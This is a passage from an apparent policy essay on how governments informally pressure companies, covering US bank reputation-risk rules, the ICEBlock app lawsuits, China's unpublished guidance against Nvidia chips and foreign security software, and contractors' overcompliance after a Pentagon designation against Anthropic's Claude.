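On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans", which cites Operation Choke Point as an example of regulators pushing banks away from lawful customers. The order gave the banking regulators 180 days to remove reputation risk from their guidance and examination manuals, as far as the law allowed. The OCC and the Federal Reserve had said earlier that year that they would stop using reputation risk in examinations.

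In April 2026, the OCC and the FDIC made the change binding on themselves with their *Prohibition on the Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026). Their examiners may no longer criticise a bank or act against it because of reputation risk. The ban also covers informal criticism, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026). This matters because the Chicago office's most effective step was a phone call. Examiners also may not encourage a bank to close accounts because of customers' political or religious views, or because the customers' lawful business is out of favour.

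The rule took effect on 9 June 2026 (Manatt, *Regulatory Prohibition on the Use of "Reputation Risk"*, 2026). The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in February and took comments until late April. According to Winthrop & Weinstine (2026), the two agencies reasoned that reputation risk does not predict bank failures and that there is no clear evidence that supervisors have saved banks money by policing it.

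The rule would have removed the Chicago office's main argument, but the office's letter also listed third-party, compliance and legal risks, which remain legitimate concerns. An outsider would struggle to tell an honest worry about compliance from a pretext. The rule would have done little about the crypto letters, since the one from March 2022 relied on an open question about filings and did not mention the bank's image.

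The order also directed regulators to look for banks that had engaged in "politicized or unlawful debanking", meaning refusing services because of a customer's beliefs or lawful business, and to punish them with fines or other measures where appropriate. People who lost accounts over their politics may welcome this, but "politicized" is about as hard to define as "reputation", and the same supervisors judge whether a bank has complied. Banks may now keep doubtful accounts open to please their examiners, where before they might have closed them for the same reason.

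### ICEBlock

In 2025 software developer Joshua Aaron released ICEBlock, an iPhone app for reporting sightings of agents from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Attorney General Pam Bondi said on 30 June that Aaron had "better watch out". Apple removed the app from its store on 2 October. Bondi told Fox News that the Justice Department had contacted Apple that day "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app", and that Apple had done so, as quoted in MediaPost's *Trump Admin Battles ICEBlock Creator Over App Store Ouster*.

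Bondi argued that ICEBlock put agents at risk. A gunman had attacked an ICE office in Dallas the week before, and officials said he had looked up apps that track agents. Aaron replied that ICEBlock "neither enables nor encourages confrontation". Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks, and it told Aaron that the app broke its rules on objectionable content. Those rules gave Apple wide discretion, much as PayPal's terms had given PayPal in 2010.

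The Justice Department can prosecute companies, though it does not license app stores, and it was already suing Apple for allegedly running a monopoly. Losing access to Apple's store is also harder to work around than losing a bank account. A merchant can apply to another bank, but an iPhone developer in the United States has no comparable way to reach users outside the store.

Bondi did not try to hide her role, and her public boast became central to the lawsuits. Aaron sued Bondi and other officials in Washington in December 2025, but did not sue Apple (Bloomberg Government, *Bondi, Noem Sued for Pushing Apple to Block Anti-ICE App*, 2025). Calvert (2026) wrote in *Free Speech, Jawboning, and Aaron v. Bondi* that such a case was only a matter of time after the Supreme Court's two 2024 rulings on jawboning, including *Vullo*. The *Amended Complaint* (2026), which the Electronic Frontier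 Foundation filed in March as Aaron's co-counsel, quotes Bondi's statement in its opening paragraph.

The government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Aaron had shown no injury beyond a speculative chill on speech and that nothing officials had said amounted to a threat, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*. The *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) repeats much of this argument against the new complaint. Aaron answered in April that Bondi's public statements tied the removal to the government. The motion still appears to be pending.

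A parallel case in Illinois moved faster. Kae Rosado ran a Facebook group called "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland", and Mark Hodges made Eyes Up, an app that archives videos of ICE activity. Meta had removed the group and Apple the app in the same wave. On 17 April 2026 Judge Jorge Alonso barred the officials from continuing the pressure while the case went on. According to *Rosado v. Bondi* (Gibson and Hefter, 2026), he reasoned that officials had demanded the removals and hinted that the two companies might face prosecution if they refused. Alonso called the officials' social media posts "thinly veiled threats", according to Engadget's *Judge sides with creators of banned ICE trackers*.

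In November 2026 the government settled and accepted a permanent version of that order, according to Focal News' *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026). The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which represented Rosado and Hodges, described the settlement in *VICTORY* as an end to government censorship. It is a win for Rosado and Hodges, but Aaron was not part of the case, and a trial judge's ruling in Illinois does not bind the judge in Washington, who may read similar statements differently.

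### How far the comparison with AI suppliers goes

Hegseth's order asked military contractors to drop a lawful business partner when they had no legal duty to do so, much as the FDIC's Chicago office had asked of its bank. The FDIC supervisor admitted in a private email that the legal position was weak, and government lawyers made an equivalent admission in court about Hegseth's post. A contractor that uses several AI models has little reason to fight for one of them. A cloud company could not tell whether it counted as a "partner" of the military, just as a banker could not tell how much reputation risk was too much.

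A bank supervisor has much more power over a bank than a purchasing officer has over a software company. In 2011 the FDIC wanted one bank to stop lending against customers' expected tax refunds, a legal product that it considered risky. After persuasion failed, it sent hundreds of examiners to gather evidence in an unannounced review of 250 tax preparers who worked with the bank in 36 states. By April 2012 all three FDIC-supervised banks that offered these loans had stopped.

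A bank also can't escape supervision, because changing its type of licence only gives it a different supervisor. A government acting purely as a customer can only stop buying, and a contractor that values its freedom more than its defence sales can give up those sales. The break is also disruptive for the customer. The Pentagon allowed itself six months to replace Claude, whereas the FDIC loses nothing when a bank drops a payday lender.

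The Pentagon also has a better reason to be involved than the FDIC did. It uses Claude, so it has a direct interest in what the model's licence forbids, at least on its own systems, whereas the FDIC was judging the banks' customers.

Bank supervisors also benefit from secrecy. Federal rules generally stop a bank from revealing what its examiners said, so a customer may never find out why it lost its account. US government purchasing leaves more of a written record, in contract clauses, formal findings and notices, and Anthropic used that record in court.

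The comparison is closer when the government acts as more than a customer. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, and Trump warned Anthropic of criminal consequences. An ordinary buyer could do neither. The government is also more than a customer to some contractors. Google sells AI to the Pentagon and owns part of Anthropic, and the Justice Department has sued it twice over alleged monopolies. When an official tells such a company whom to avoid, it has to consider more than the value of the contract.

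## China's unpublished instructions to technology buyers

Chinese technology companies depend on several regulators. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, registers the chatbots they offer to the public. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issues their telecoms licences, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, has a say over big investment projects. An official at any of the three can ask a company to avoid a foreign product, and the company has good reason to agree.

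These requests are common and are known as window guidance, meaning oral or unpublished instructions from a regulator to companies. The term comes from central banking, where officials used such guidance to tell banks how much to lend. Regulators may give the instructions in a meeting, by phone or in a notice that the recipients keep private. Outsiders usually learn of them from journalists who have spoken to someone involved, and the supplier that loses the sale may find out the same way.

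### Nvidia's chips

The best-known cases concern Nvidia, the American company whose processors train many of the largest AI models. The United States has barred it from selling its leading AI chips to China since 2022 (Fortune, 2025), so Nvidia made weaker ones for Chinese customers. One of these, the H20, brought in $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025 (Nvidia, 2025). The US government began requiring a licence for it in April, then said in July that sales could resume.

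Beijing's public response was brief. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the CAC summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain alleged security risks in the H20 and submit proof. The CAC cited China's laws on network security, data security and personal information. Chen noted in *For Nvidia* that a summons need not lead to a formal investigation, and took this one as a political signal to a domestic audience.

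Officials said much more in private. According to Notebookcheck, a remark by US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick on 15 July angered senior Chinese officials, and within a week the CAC used window guidance to tell ByteDance and Alibaba to halt new H20 orders. MIIT repeated the message in conversations with companies. The NDRC then asked firms to stop buying Nvidia chips altogether.

Other reports from that August describe something milder. Al Jazeera's *China raises concerns over Nvidia's H20 chips with local firms* cites three people who told Reuters that officials had summoned Tencent, ByteDance and others to explain their H20 purchases. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that a range of companies also received notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. Bloomberg's sources said the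 notices were not an outright ban, according to the version carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). Business Standard cited both a Reuters report that nobody had ordered companies to stop buying and a report by The Information that the CAC had told three companies to suspend purchases entirely. Both could be true if different agencies gave different companies different instructions.

In September 2025 the CAC gave a more direct instruction, telling companies including Alibaba to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several companies had been planning to buy tens of thousands of the chips.

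Attention then moved to the H200, a much stronger chip that Washington had decided to let Nvidia sell. Reports of Beijing's position changed almost weekly in January 2026:

- Officials told companies to pause orders, and considered making each buyer of H200s also buy a share of Chinese chips, according to The Decoder (2026). On 8 January Bloomberg expected approval for commercial use within the quarter, but not for the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure or state-owned companies.
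- Days later, officials told some companies to buy the chip only when "necessary", without defining the word. University research was one possible exception, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026).
- In the same week customs authorities told customs agents that the H200 could not enter China. One person described the officials' wording as "basically a ban for now", in The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted*.

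By May the US Commerce Department had cleared H200 sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not formally approved the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026). Nvidia shipped its first H200s to China in the quarter to 26 July, according to TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026).

In September MIIT asked ByteDance and Alibaba how many of a newer workstation chip, the RTX PRO 5500, they planned to buy, and told some companies that it intended to approve the purchases. This comes from two people quoted by The Information, and Reuters could not verify it (*China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips*, 2026). In November Nvidia forecast $130 billion in revenue for its next quarter, assuming none from data-centre processors in China (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up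 103% YoY*, 2026).

Chinese officials had some grounds for concern. US legislators were proposing mandatory features for exported chips, and Nvidia warns investors that Washington may require tracking and throttling mechanisms that could disable the chips. Nvidia denies that the H20 has any such weakness. A source told Reuters that officials also worried that the paperwork Nvidia's buyers had to submit to the US government might reveal their clients' data.

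### Data centres and security software

Two people told Reuters that Beijing had instructed new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips (Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, 2025). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove the foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. Governments often attach conditions to subsidies, but Beijing did not publish this one. If it had, a builder whose project is 35% complete would know whether it could keep its Nvidia chips.

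In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told domestic companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms, out of concern that it could send confidential information abroad. The Times of Israel's *Beijing tells local firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software* cited two unnamed people, and Reuters could not establish how many companies had received the notice. A later version cited three people and put the number of vendors at more than a dozen, according to Fox Business' *China bans dozen US and Israeli cybersecurity firms over national security concerns*.

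Bloomberg's reporters then saw the directive itself. Lee (2026) reported in *China bans cybersecurity products from top US, Israeli firms* that it told organisations to find any products from the listed vendors and replace them with Chinese ones in the first half of 2026. The directive accused the vendors of ties to intelligence agencies but gave no evidence. Bloomberg also saw a notice from the securities regulator, dated 19 December 2025, that cited unspecified "security issues" in Palo Alto Networks products. This suggests each sector's regulator was passing the instruction on to the firms it supervised.

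The list looks careless, since CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, Recorded Future and Claroty told Bloomberg that they sell nothing in China. Orca Security said nobody had notified it. Still, the worry behind the list is the same one that led the United States to remove Kaspersky software from federal agencies. The Chinese deadline passed in June, but outsiders have little way to check whether companies met it, because a bank can replace its firewall without telling anyone.

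### What China publishes

China's published rules could achieve much of what its unpublished instructions do. Its procurement law generally requires agencies to buy domestic goods, and governments publish catalogues of what agencies must buy through central purchasing. In December 2023 a state testing centre published a list of processors and operating systems that it considered secure and reliable, all from Chinese suppliers.

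The CAC can carry out a cybersecurity review when it has security concerns about a particular product. In May 2023 it announced that memory chips from the American company Micron had failed such a review and that operators of critical infrastructure should stop buying them. The CAC gave few technical details, but Micron could read the decision and estimate the cost, and companies outside critical infrastructure could see that the order did not cover them.

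The CAC could presumably have reviewed the H20 in the same way. A year after the summons, Nvidia still described the matter only as public questioning that had discouraged customers, and said it had replied. China's antitrust regulators did bring a formal case against the company. On 15 September 2025 they published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions on its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company, by selling degraded chips to Chinese customers. Nvidia had degraded the chips to comply with US law. That same week the CAC was telling companies not to buy one of them.

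Officials have not explained why they keep the chip instructions unpublished, but the cases suggest some reasons. Unpublished instructions are easy to reverse, and Beijing changed its position on the H200 several times in a month. Officials can also make exceptions, such as allowing a university laboratory to buy a chip that a state-owned bank cannot. Chinese companies still need Nvidia's processors to train large models, so a published ban might hurt them more than it hurts Nvidia.

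Trade law gives officials another reason not to publish their instructions. When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it agreed to enforce only trade measures it had published. An import ban communicated only in conversations with customs agents seems to break that promise, but another government would first have to prove that the ban exists, and publishing it would supply the proof. The security software instruction also came out during an uneasy trade truce, as Washington and Beijing prepared for a visit by President Trump.

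Because the instructions are unpublished, companies that must obey them cannot tell what "necessary" means, and a competitor with better connections may get a more generous answer.

### How good the evidence is

Most of the reports rely on anonymous sources. Dozens of outlets repeated a few original stories from Reuters, Bloomberg, The Information and the Financial Times, so the number of articles overstates the number of sources. Databases can also make a report look more certain than it is. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025) says the government "reportedly" restricted chips in state-funded data centres, but lists the measure as "in force" from 5 November, the day the story appeared.

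Nvidia's statements to investors are the best check on the chip stories, because the company can be sued for misleading them. In August 2026 it wrote that the Chinese government had "restricted" sales of the H20 and the H200 after Washington had granted licences. Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from licensed H20 sales by late 2025, according to Game Industry Library. H200 shipments made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026.

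The US licences covered only small amounts, but Nvidia shipped just a fraction of the H200s it had permission to sell, so US limits can't explain the low sales. Price probably doesn't explain them either. Nvidia paid a 25% US tariff on these chips and could not pass it on to customers, and press reports describe strong Chinese demand. Nvidia also campaigns against US export controls, so it has little reason to exaggerate Beijing's part. Its filing supports the claim that China blocked sales, although it does not identify which agency gave which instruction.

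Nvidia's total sales to China are a poorer guide to the effect of the reported instructions. Sales billed to China fell from $3.7 billion to $2.8 billion in the year to July 2025, according to Fortune, but most of that drop came before the instructions. Billing addresses also don't reliably show where products go, since Nvidia ships most products billed to Singapore elsewhere.

| First reported | Instruction | Evidence |
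|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Avoid or suspend purchases of the H20 | Unnamed sources who disagree on whether it was an order; Nvidia's statement that Beijing restricted sales |
| September 2025 | Stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel orders | Unnamed sources |
| November 2025 | Use only Chinese AI chips in state-funded data centres | Two unnamed sources |
| January 2026 | Buy the H200 only when necessary | Unnamed sources; Nvidia's statement and its shipment figures |
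| January 2026 | Replace listed US and Israeli security software | Documents that Bloomberg saw |
| September 2026 | Report planned purchases of the RTX PRO 5500 | Two unnamed sources; Reuters could not verify |

The CAC and MIIT did not answer Reuters' questions about the security software before publication. Their silence does not settle much, because officials who keep an instruction private would be unlikely to confirm it to a news agency. A state-linked social media account came closer to defending the H20 guidance, writing that Chinese consumers "certainly have the option not to buy it", as quoted by Tom's Hardware. Wisconsin defended its ban on buying from labour-law violators in much the same way. That argument applies to a ministry buying chips for its own servers, but not to a regulator telling Alibaba what to buy with its own money.

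### Comparison with the United States

Both governments put some of these instructions in writing and leave others informal. Chinese regulators sent notices about the H20 and a directive about security software. American officials said in 2025 that they expected the government to receive at least 15% of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, but by May 2026 it had published no regulation requiring this. The governments differ more in what becomes public, because the Anthropic litigation put formal findings and internal messages on the public record. No comparable process has exposed the Chinese instructions, so the public knows only what someone chose to leak.

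Chinese companies can sue a government agency over a specific decision, but a 2018 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court bars courts from hearing challenges to "administrative guidance". An agency that asks instead of ordering may therefore avoid review. A company could argue that the request was an order, but it would need proof of what an official said in a meeting, and it would be suing a regulator that controls its licences. The foreign supplier is in an even weaker position, because the instruction goes to its customers. In the United States, by contrast, both Anthropic and the Chinese company Hesai could sue the Pentagon.

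The United States and China look most alike in how buyers behave before a formal order exists. Several American agencies dropped Claude before Hegseth had signed the formal designation. In China, Nvidia sold very few H20 chips, although reports disagree on whether officials had banned them. Chinese buyers seem to have complied reluctantly, since several had ordered or planned large purchases. They could not ask a court whether the instruction was lawful, so a company that still wanted the chips had to wait for officials to change their minds.

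## Why firms do more than they are asked

On 3 March 2026, a day before Anthropic received its formal notice, lawyers who work with government contractors expected companies such as Lockheed Martin to purge Claude from their supply chains, even though the ban might fail in court, according to Reuters' *Defense contractors, like Lockheed, seen removing Anthropic's AI after Trump ban* (2026). The lawyers were predicting overcompliance, which means doing more than a rule or request requires, for fear of its enforcement or its uncertain reach. Contractors often overcomply because it is cheaper, and they can do so without agreeing with the Pentagon or believing that its order is lawful.

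### The calculation

Let D be the government revenue a firm could lose, p its own estimate of the chance that keeping a supplier triggers that loss, and c the cost of switching to another supplier. Keeping the supplier has an expected cost of p × D, so the firm drops the supplier when p × D is greater than c, that is, when p is greater than c ÷ D.

Suppose a contractor earns $100 million from the government and could replace Claude for $500,000. Switching makes financial sense if keeping Claude carries more than a 0.5% risk of losing that revenue ($500,000 ÷ $100 million). If its managers put the risk at 1%, keeping Claude has an expected cost of $1 million, twice the cost of replacing it. Few lawyers could honestly assure them that the risk is below 0.5%.

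This is why a threat with little legal weight can be enough. Suppose the contractor's lawyers are 95% sure that the order is void. If it is valid, they see a 20% chance that officials enforce it against the firm. If it is void, they still see a 2% chance that an annoyed official quietly passes the firm over for new work. The total risk is 0.05 × 0.20 plus 0.95 × 0.02, or 2.9%, nearly six times the threshold. Even if the lawyers were certain that the order was void, the risk would be 2%, four times the threshold.

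The threshold varies widely with how much a firm sells to the government and how hard the supplier is to replace. All figures in this table are illustrative.

| Invented firm | D | c | Drops the supplier if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large contractor that already pays for several models | $1 billion | $100,000 | 0.01% |
| Contractor in the example above | $100 million | $500,000 | 0.5% |
| Software company that built its product around Claude | $20 million | $6 million | 30% |
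| Retailer with a small government sideline | $200,000 | $500,000 | Never, since c is larger than D |

Lockheed looks like the first firm. It expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single model vendor, according to an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2026). Some companies that TechNet represents are closer to the third, since they found no workable substitute for Claude on some tasks. They have more reason to wait to see what a court does.

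Overcompliance is easiest to see in the firm's private business, where it has to repeat the calculation. Once the invented contractor has removed Claude from its Pentagon work, as the designation required, it must decide whether to keep using Claude for its other customers. Suppose removing it there would cost another $500,000. If officials have never shown interest in a contractor's private dealings, the firm might put the risk at 0.1%, an expected loss of $100,000, and keep Claude. But Hegseth's post forbade private dealings as well. If reading it leads the firm to raise its estimate to 1%, the expected loss becomes $1 million, and the firm removes Claude from products the military doesn't use.

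### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats p as a number a firm can estimate, but in March 2026 many firms could not even tell which of their activities were at risk. The law firm Goodwin (2026) described contractors as "scrambling to understand" whether they could use Anthropic's tools, deliver them to agencies or make any purchase that involved them.

Small companies had the hardest time. ACT | The App Association filed *Motion of ACT* (2026) in the D.C. Circuit on behalf of small software developers. The accompanying brief describes a two-person startup that sells logistics software to a Pentagon prime contractor. The startup wrote all its testing software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but nothing in the finished product shows this. In another example, a contractor's developer relies on more than 800 open-source packages and cannot know which of their volunteer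 maintainers used Claude. A firm like this cannot eliminate its risk, however much it spends.

Uncertainty also affects firms further down the supply chain. ACT warned that customers might "assume the worst" to protect their own government contracts. It asked whether a developer who writes medical records software with Claude could cause legal trouble for a hospital that also has a contract with the Department of Veterans Affairs. The developer sells nothing to the government but could lose the hospital's business, and the likelihood of that depends on how nervous the hospital is. ACT expected small firms to respond by building two versions of the same product, using different models for different customers.

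Guessing about compliance is riskier when a contractor has to sign a statement. The Pentagon's March removal memo required contractors to confirm in writing, within 180 days, that they had complied, and a knowingly false confirmation can lead to liability under the False Claims Act. According to TechNet, the memo also prohibited waivers, though the Pentagon's chief information officer could grant temporary exemptions in "rare and extraordinary circumstances". TechNet reported that officials wanted contractors to start complying within days or weeks. If a contractor cannot trace where Claude was used, removing it altogether may be the easiest way to sign honestly.

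Other deadlines were shorter still. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) explained that one standard contract clause gives a contractor three business days to report that it has used a banned product, and ten to report how it will fix the problem. McCarter & English's *Don’t Panic! How Federal Contractors Should Navigate the Anthropic Designation* advised having senior executives and the board decide how to respond, because a decision made lower down "create[s] personal exposure if things go wrong". A manager who keeps Claude gets little credit if that turns out to be right, but might lose a career if it turns out to be wrong. Dropping Claude can therefore be in the manager's interest even when it is not in the company's.

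Lawyers also encouraged firms to do more than was required, though their advice fell short of a "purge". Mayer Brown said the contract clauses did not stop a contractor from dealing with Anthropic commercially. It still advised contractors to list every use of Claude in their government work, look for alternatives and prepare for questions about contracts that the designation did not cover. JD Supra's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* gave similar advice, even though it said no binding exclusion existed at the time. After a California judge blocked the ban on 26 March, Taft's *Federal Court Enjoins Trump Administration’s Anthropic Ban for Government Contractors* still recommended "measured caution" because the government could appeal.

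This was sound advice, but it also gave clients reason to think the risk was real. The law firms disagreed on whether contractors already had a duty to act. McCarter & English told contractors there was no federal contract clause and no compliance deadline. Mayer Brown pointed to clauses in existing contracts, including one that requires contractors to "mitigate supply chain risk", and warned that continued use of Claude might breach it even if no official had told the contractor to stop. A client who read both would have had trouble putting the risk below half a percent.

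One rule discouraged overcompliance. When the government changes how a contractor must do its work, the contractor can request an equitable adjustment to recover the extra cost. McCarter & English advised clients to get written direction from a contracting officer first, and to tie each cost to a particular contract. A contractor that removes Claude because of a social media post would probably have to pay for the change itself, but if it waits for a letter, the government might pay, saving it up to the full cost of the change, c.

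Firms also worry about becoming the next target. Judge Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, observed that making a public example of someone works by deterring others, and presumed that the targets of that deterrence here were other AI companies and defence contractors. TechNet and its fellow trade groups told her that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling for the Pentagon may have strengthened that fear. CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision lets the government treat openly stated licence terms as a supply-chain risk.

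The supplier can do little to change this calculation. If the invented contractor spends $2 million a year on Claude, Anthropic loses $2 million when it leaves, but the contractor does not count that loss. Anthropic could offer a discount, but no discount on a $2 million account can insure a customer against losing $100 million. It can also try to lower p by explaining the law. Soon after Hegseth's post, Anthropic told customers that the designation could only cover the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts and that Hegseth had no statutory authority to go further. Both points were correct on the narrower statute, as the California court later held. But customers needed to know whether the Pentagon would stay within those limits, and Anthropic could not promise that it would.

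### How Anthropic's customers responded

The Pentagon spent very little on Claude compared with Anthropic's total sales. Contracting records showed only $2 million in payments under the agreement, which had a $200 million ceiling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business*. Anthropic's sales were then running at $14 billion a year. One investor quoted by Fortune (2026) expected no "real negative impact" because this was only one contract.

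Anthropic expected much worse, because it was considering its customers' government revenue as well as its own. It told the California court that the full set of measures, if they stood, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100%. It also forecast that its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would have been about a seventh of the annual revenue rate it had reported in February.

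Those figures are Anthropic's own forecasts, made for a lawsuit in which it had to show harm. They also assume that it could no longer do any business with federal agencies or defence contractors. Much of the predicted loss would therefore have come from firms obeying the orders as written. The forecasts don't show how many customers would have left without being told to, and a range as wide as 50 to 100% suggests that Anthropic did not know.

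The court record has stronger evidence that customers were worried than that they left. More than a hundred corporate customers sent inquiries expressing "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", and investors raised similar concerns, but an inquiry does not commit a customer to leaving. Judge Lin also found it undisputed that contractors using Claude in government work had begun to review their reliance on it and in many cases were looking to end it.

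The only switch she described in detail was the Anthropic partner's move to a rival model for its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) work. The FDA is not part of the Pentagon, so the supply-chain designation did not apply to that work. But the president's order did, and the FDA's parent department had announced that it was disabling Claude. The partner may only have been doing what its customer now had to ask for. The switch shows pressure passing through a supply chain, but it may not be a case of overcompliance.

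Defence companies reportedly behaved in a similar way. The managing partner of the investment firm J2 Ventures told CNBC that ten companies it backs had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. The partner explained that companies with large defence contracts are "very strict in their interpretation" of requirements. The ten companies moved within days of the posts, before any contract required it, but they dropped Claude only for defence work, which is roughly where the legal limit turned out to be.

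Microsoft had far more to lose, but its lawyers studied the designation and drew the same line, concluding that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. Microsoft had two advantages that ACT's members lack. It has a large legal department that can work out what an order means, and it was probably also confident that the Pentagon could not easily do without it.

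Some of the strongest signs of spreading caution came from legal software vendors. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Clash With Pentagon Puts Legal Tech Vendors on Edge* (2026) found them reviewing their use of Claude because of what clients might think. Filevine, which makes software for running law firms, was discussing the matter with federal agencies. A senior executive at FTI Technology was ready to move any "spooked" client to an OpenAI model. The head of August, a startup, had already heard from clients worried about their own compliance.

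Most of these companies can run on several models, so c, the cost of switching, is low, and a client's mild discomfort is enough to make them switch. The cost is not zero, however. Spellbook's chief executive thought Claude was probably the best model for legal work and expected his product to get worse if the company had to fall back on another.

Inside the military, some people did less than the order required. Users and contractors told Air Force Times that they were reluctant to give up tools they considered better than the alternatives. Some delayed the switch, and others were preparing to return to Claude once the dispute ended. A soldier or IT contractor who switches early loses a useful tool and gains nothing personally.

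The trade groups' testimony helps explain how contractors reason, but it can't establish how many overcomplied. TechNet and ACT both filed in support of Anthropic and described their members' problems without naming companies. ACT presented its examples as common scenarios drawn from conversations with members. Neither group counted how many members had dropped Claude, or how many had done so in work that the designation did not cover.

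The government answered that Anthropic had not really suffered, citing news stories from April and June 2026 about the company's rising revenue. Judge Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after 26 March, when she had blocked the president's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under one of the two statutes. According to Mondaq (2026), the government reported by 6 April that it had restored access to Anthropic's products and told contractors to reinstate them. Growth under those conditions isn't evidence of what would have happened if the orders had stayed in force.

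The designation under the other statute, section 4713, remained in force, and A&O Shearman pointed out that some duties for contractors remained with it. Anthropic's revenue therefore rose while the Pentagon was still formally excluding it. This suggests that the narrower exclusion did limited damage to the company as a whole, and that the fear did not put off enough customers to stop its growth. Anthropic could still have lost a lot of business from defence contractors, since rising sales elsewhere could easily have hidden those losses.

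### Banks, charities and telecoms equipment

Banking offers better measurements. US banks must watch for money laundering and can face large penalties if they miss it, but the law does not require them to turn away whole types of customer. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a national survey of more than 400 banks, including those along the border with Mexico. It estimated that 80% of the border banks had closed accounts for reasons related to money-laundering risk, and that 80% had limited or refused accounts for some types of customer because those customers drew closer attention from regulators. Both estimates had a margin of error of 11 percentage points.

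The second figure is closer to overcompliance, because a bank that refuses an honest currency-exchange business to avoid a difficult examination is protecting itself, not doing its job as it would be if it closed an account after spotting suspicious transfers. The survey relied on the banks' own explanations, which have the same weakness as the closure letters from the Operation Choke Point years. Still, the pattern fits the formula, with c as the profit lost on a small account.

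Sanctions have a similar effect on lawful payments. In 2017 the Charity & Security Network, an association of nonprofit groups, published a survey of a random sample of about 300 US charities that work abroad. Roughly two-thirds reported trouble with their banks. Delayed transfers, higher fees and extra paperwork were much more common than closed accounts. Such obstacles are a cheaper form of overcompliance than refusal and are harder to challenge. The survey cannot separate the effect of sanctions from that of rules on money laundering and terrorist financing, and the association campaigns on the issue.

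Clear rules leave a smaller gap between what is required and what feels safe, as Section 889, the 2018 ban on Huawei and ZTE equipment, shows. According to McCarter & English, contractors knew what the law prohibited, when they had to comply and what counted as a violation. The ban covered equipment used outside government work, so a contractor that replaced that equipment was obeying the law rather than exceeding it.

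Clear rules also helped contractors get their money back. According to the law firm McCarter & English, contractors that recovered their section 889 costs had kept careful records as they went and tied the costs to particular contracts. Those that tried to reconstruct their spending later mostly failed. This account comes from the firm's experience, not a survey, and doesn't measure how many contractors removed more equipment than they had to.

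### Prudence or overcompliance

Dropping a contested supplier may simply be good management. A company whose supplier is in a legal fight with the company's biggest customer would be careless not to line up a replacement. McCarter & English warned against overreacting but still told contractors to treat AI platforms permanently as dependencies that "can disappear overnight". Some customers may also have shared the Pentagon's doubts about a vendor that limits how its product may be used.

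I would be a mistake to treat prudence and overcompliance as opposites, because the same decision can be both.

A contractor that leaves because p × D is greater than c is acting in its owners' interest, but the source of the risk matters. A firm that fears Claude will fail or Anthropic will cut off access is managing a normal supply risk. But if it fears that an official will punish it for lawful private business, the official has obtained through fear something that no statute allowed.

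Several kinds of evidence could tell the two apart:

- **Where the firm removed Claude.** Removal from Pentagon work fits both explanations. Removal from purely private products points to fear of the government.
- **Who left.** Doubts about Claude's reliability should affect a hospital chain and a missile maker that use it in the same way. Fear of punishment should grow with a firm's government revenue.
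- **When it came back.** A firm that feared enforcement should have returned soon after the March injunction. One that distrusted the product would have stayed away.
- **What its managers wrote at the time.** Internal emails showed why the FDIC's Chicago office pressed a bank to drop a payday lender, and a contractor's emails could do the same here.

The public evidence suggests prudence, at least among larger firms. Microsoft and the J2 Ventures companies limited their restrictions to defence work. But a company that quietly drops a supplier has no reason to announce it, and the injunction came only 27 days after Hegseth's post, before many firms could have finished replacing anything. The most useful data would be Anthropic's renewal records, sorted by how much each customer sells to the government. Losses among customers with no federal work would show the ordinary effect of bad publicity,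 and any losses beyond that level in contractors' private business would be a fair estimate of overcompliance.

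## When persuasion becomes unlawful coercion

A supplier that loses customers because an official frightened them can sue, and in the United States it will often argue that the official violated its freedom of speech. The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge that freedom, and courts apply it to officials who get private firms to suppress speech for them. The supplier has to show that the official coerced the customer, rather than persuaded it, and did so to punish or suppress something the supplier had said. An official who coerces a cloud company into dropping a model to help a friend who sells a competing one may be corrupt, but has not violated the First Amendment.

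### Book lists and card payments

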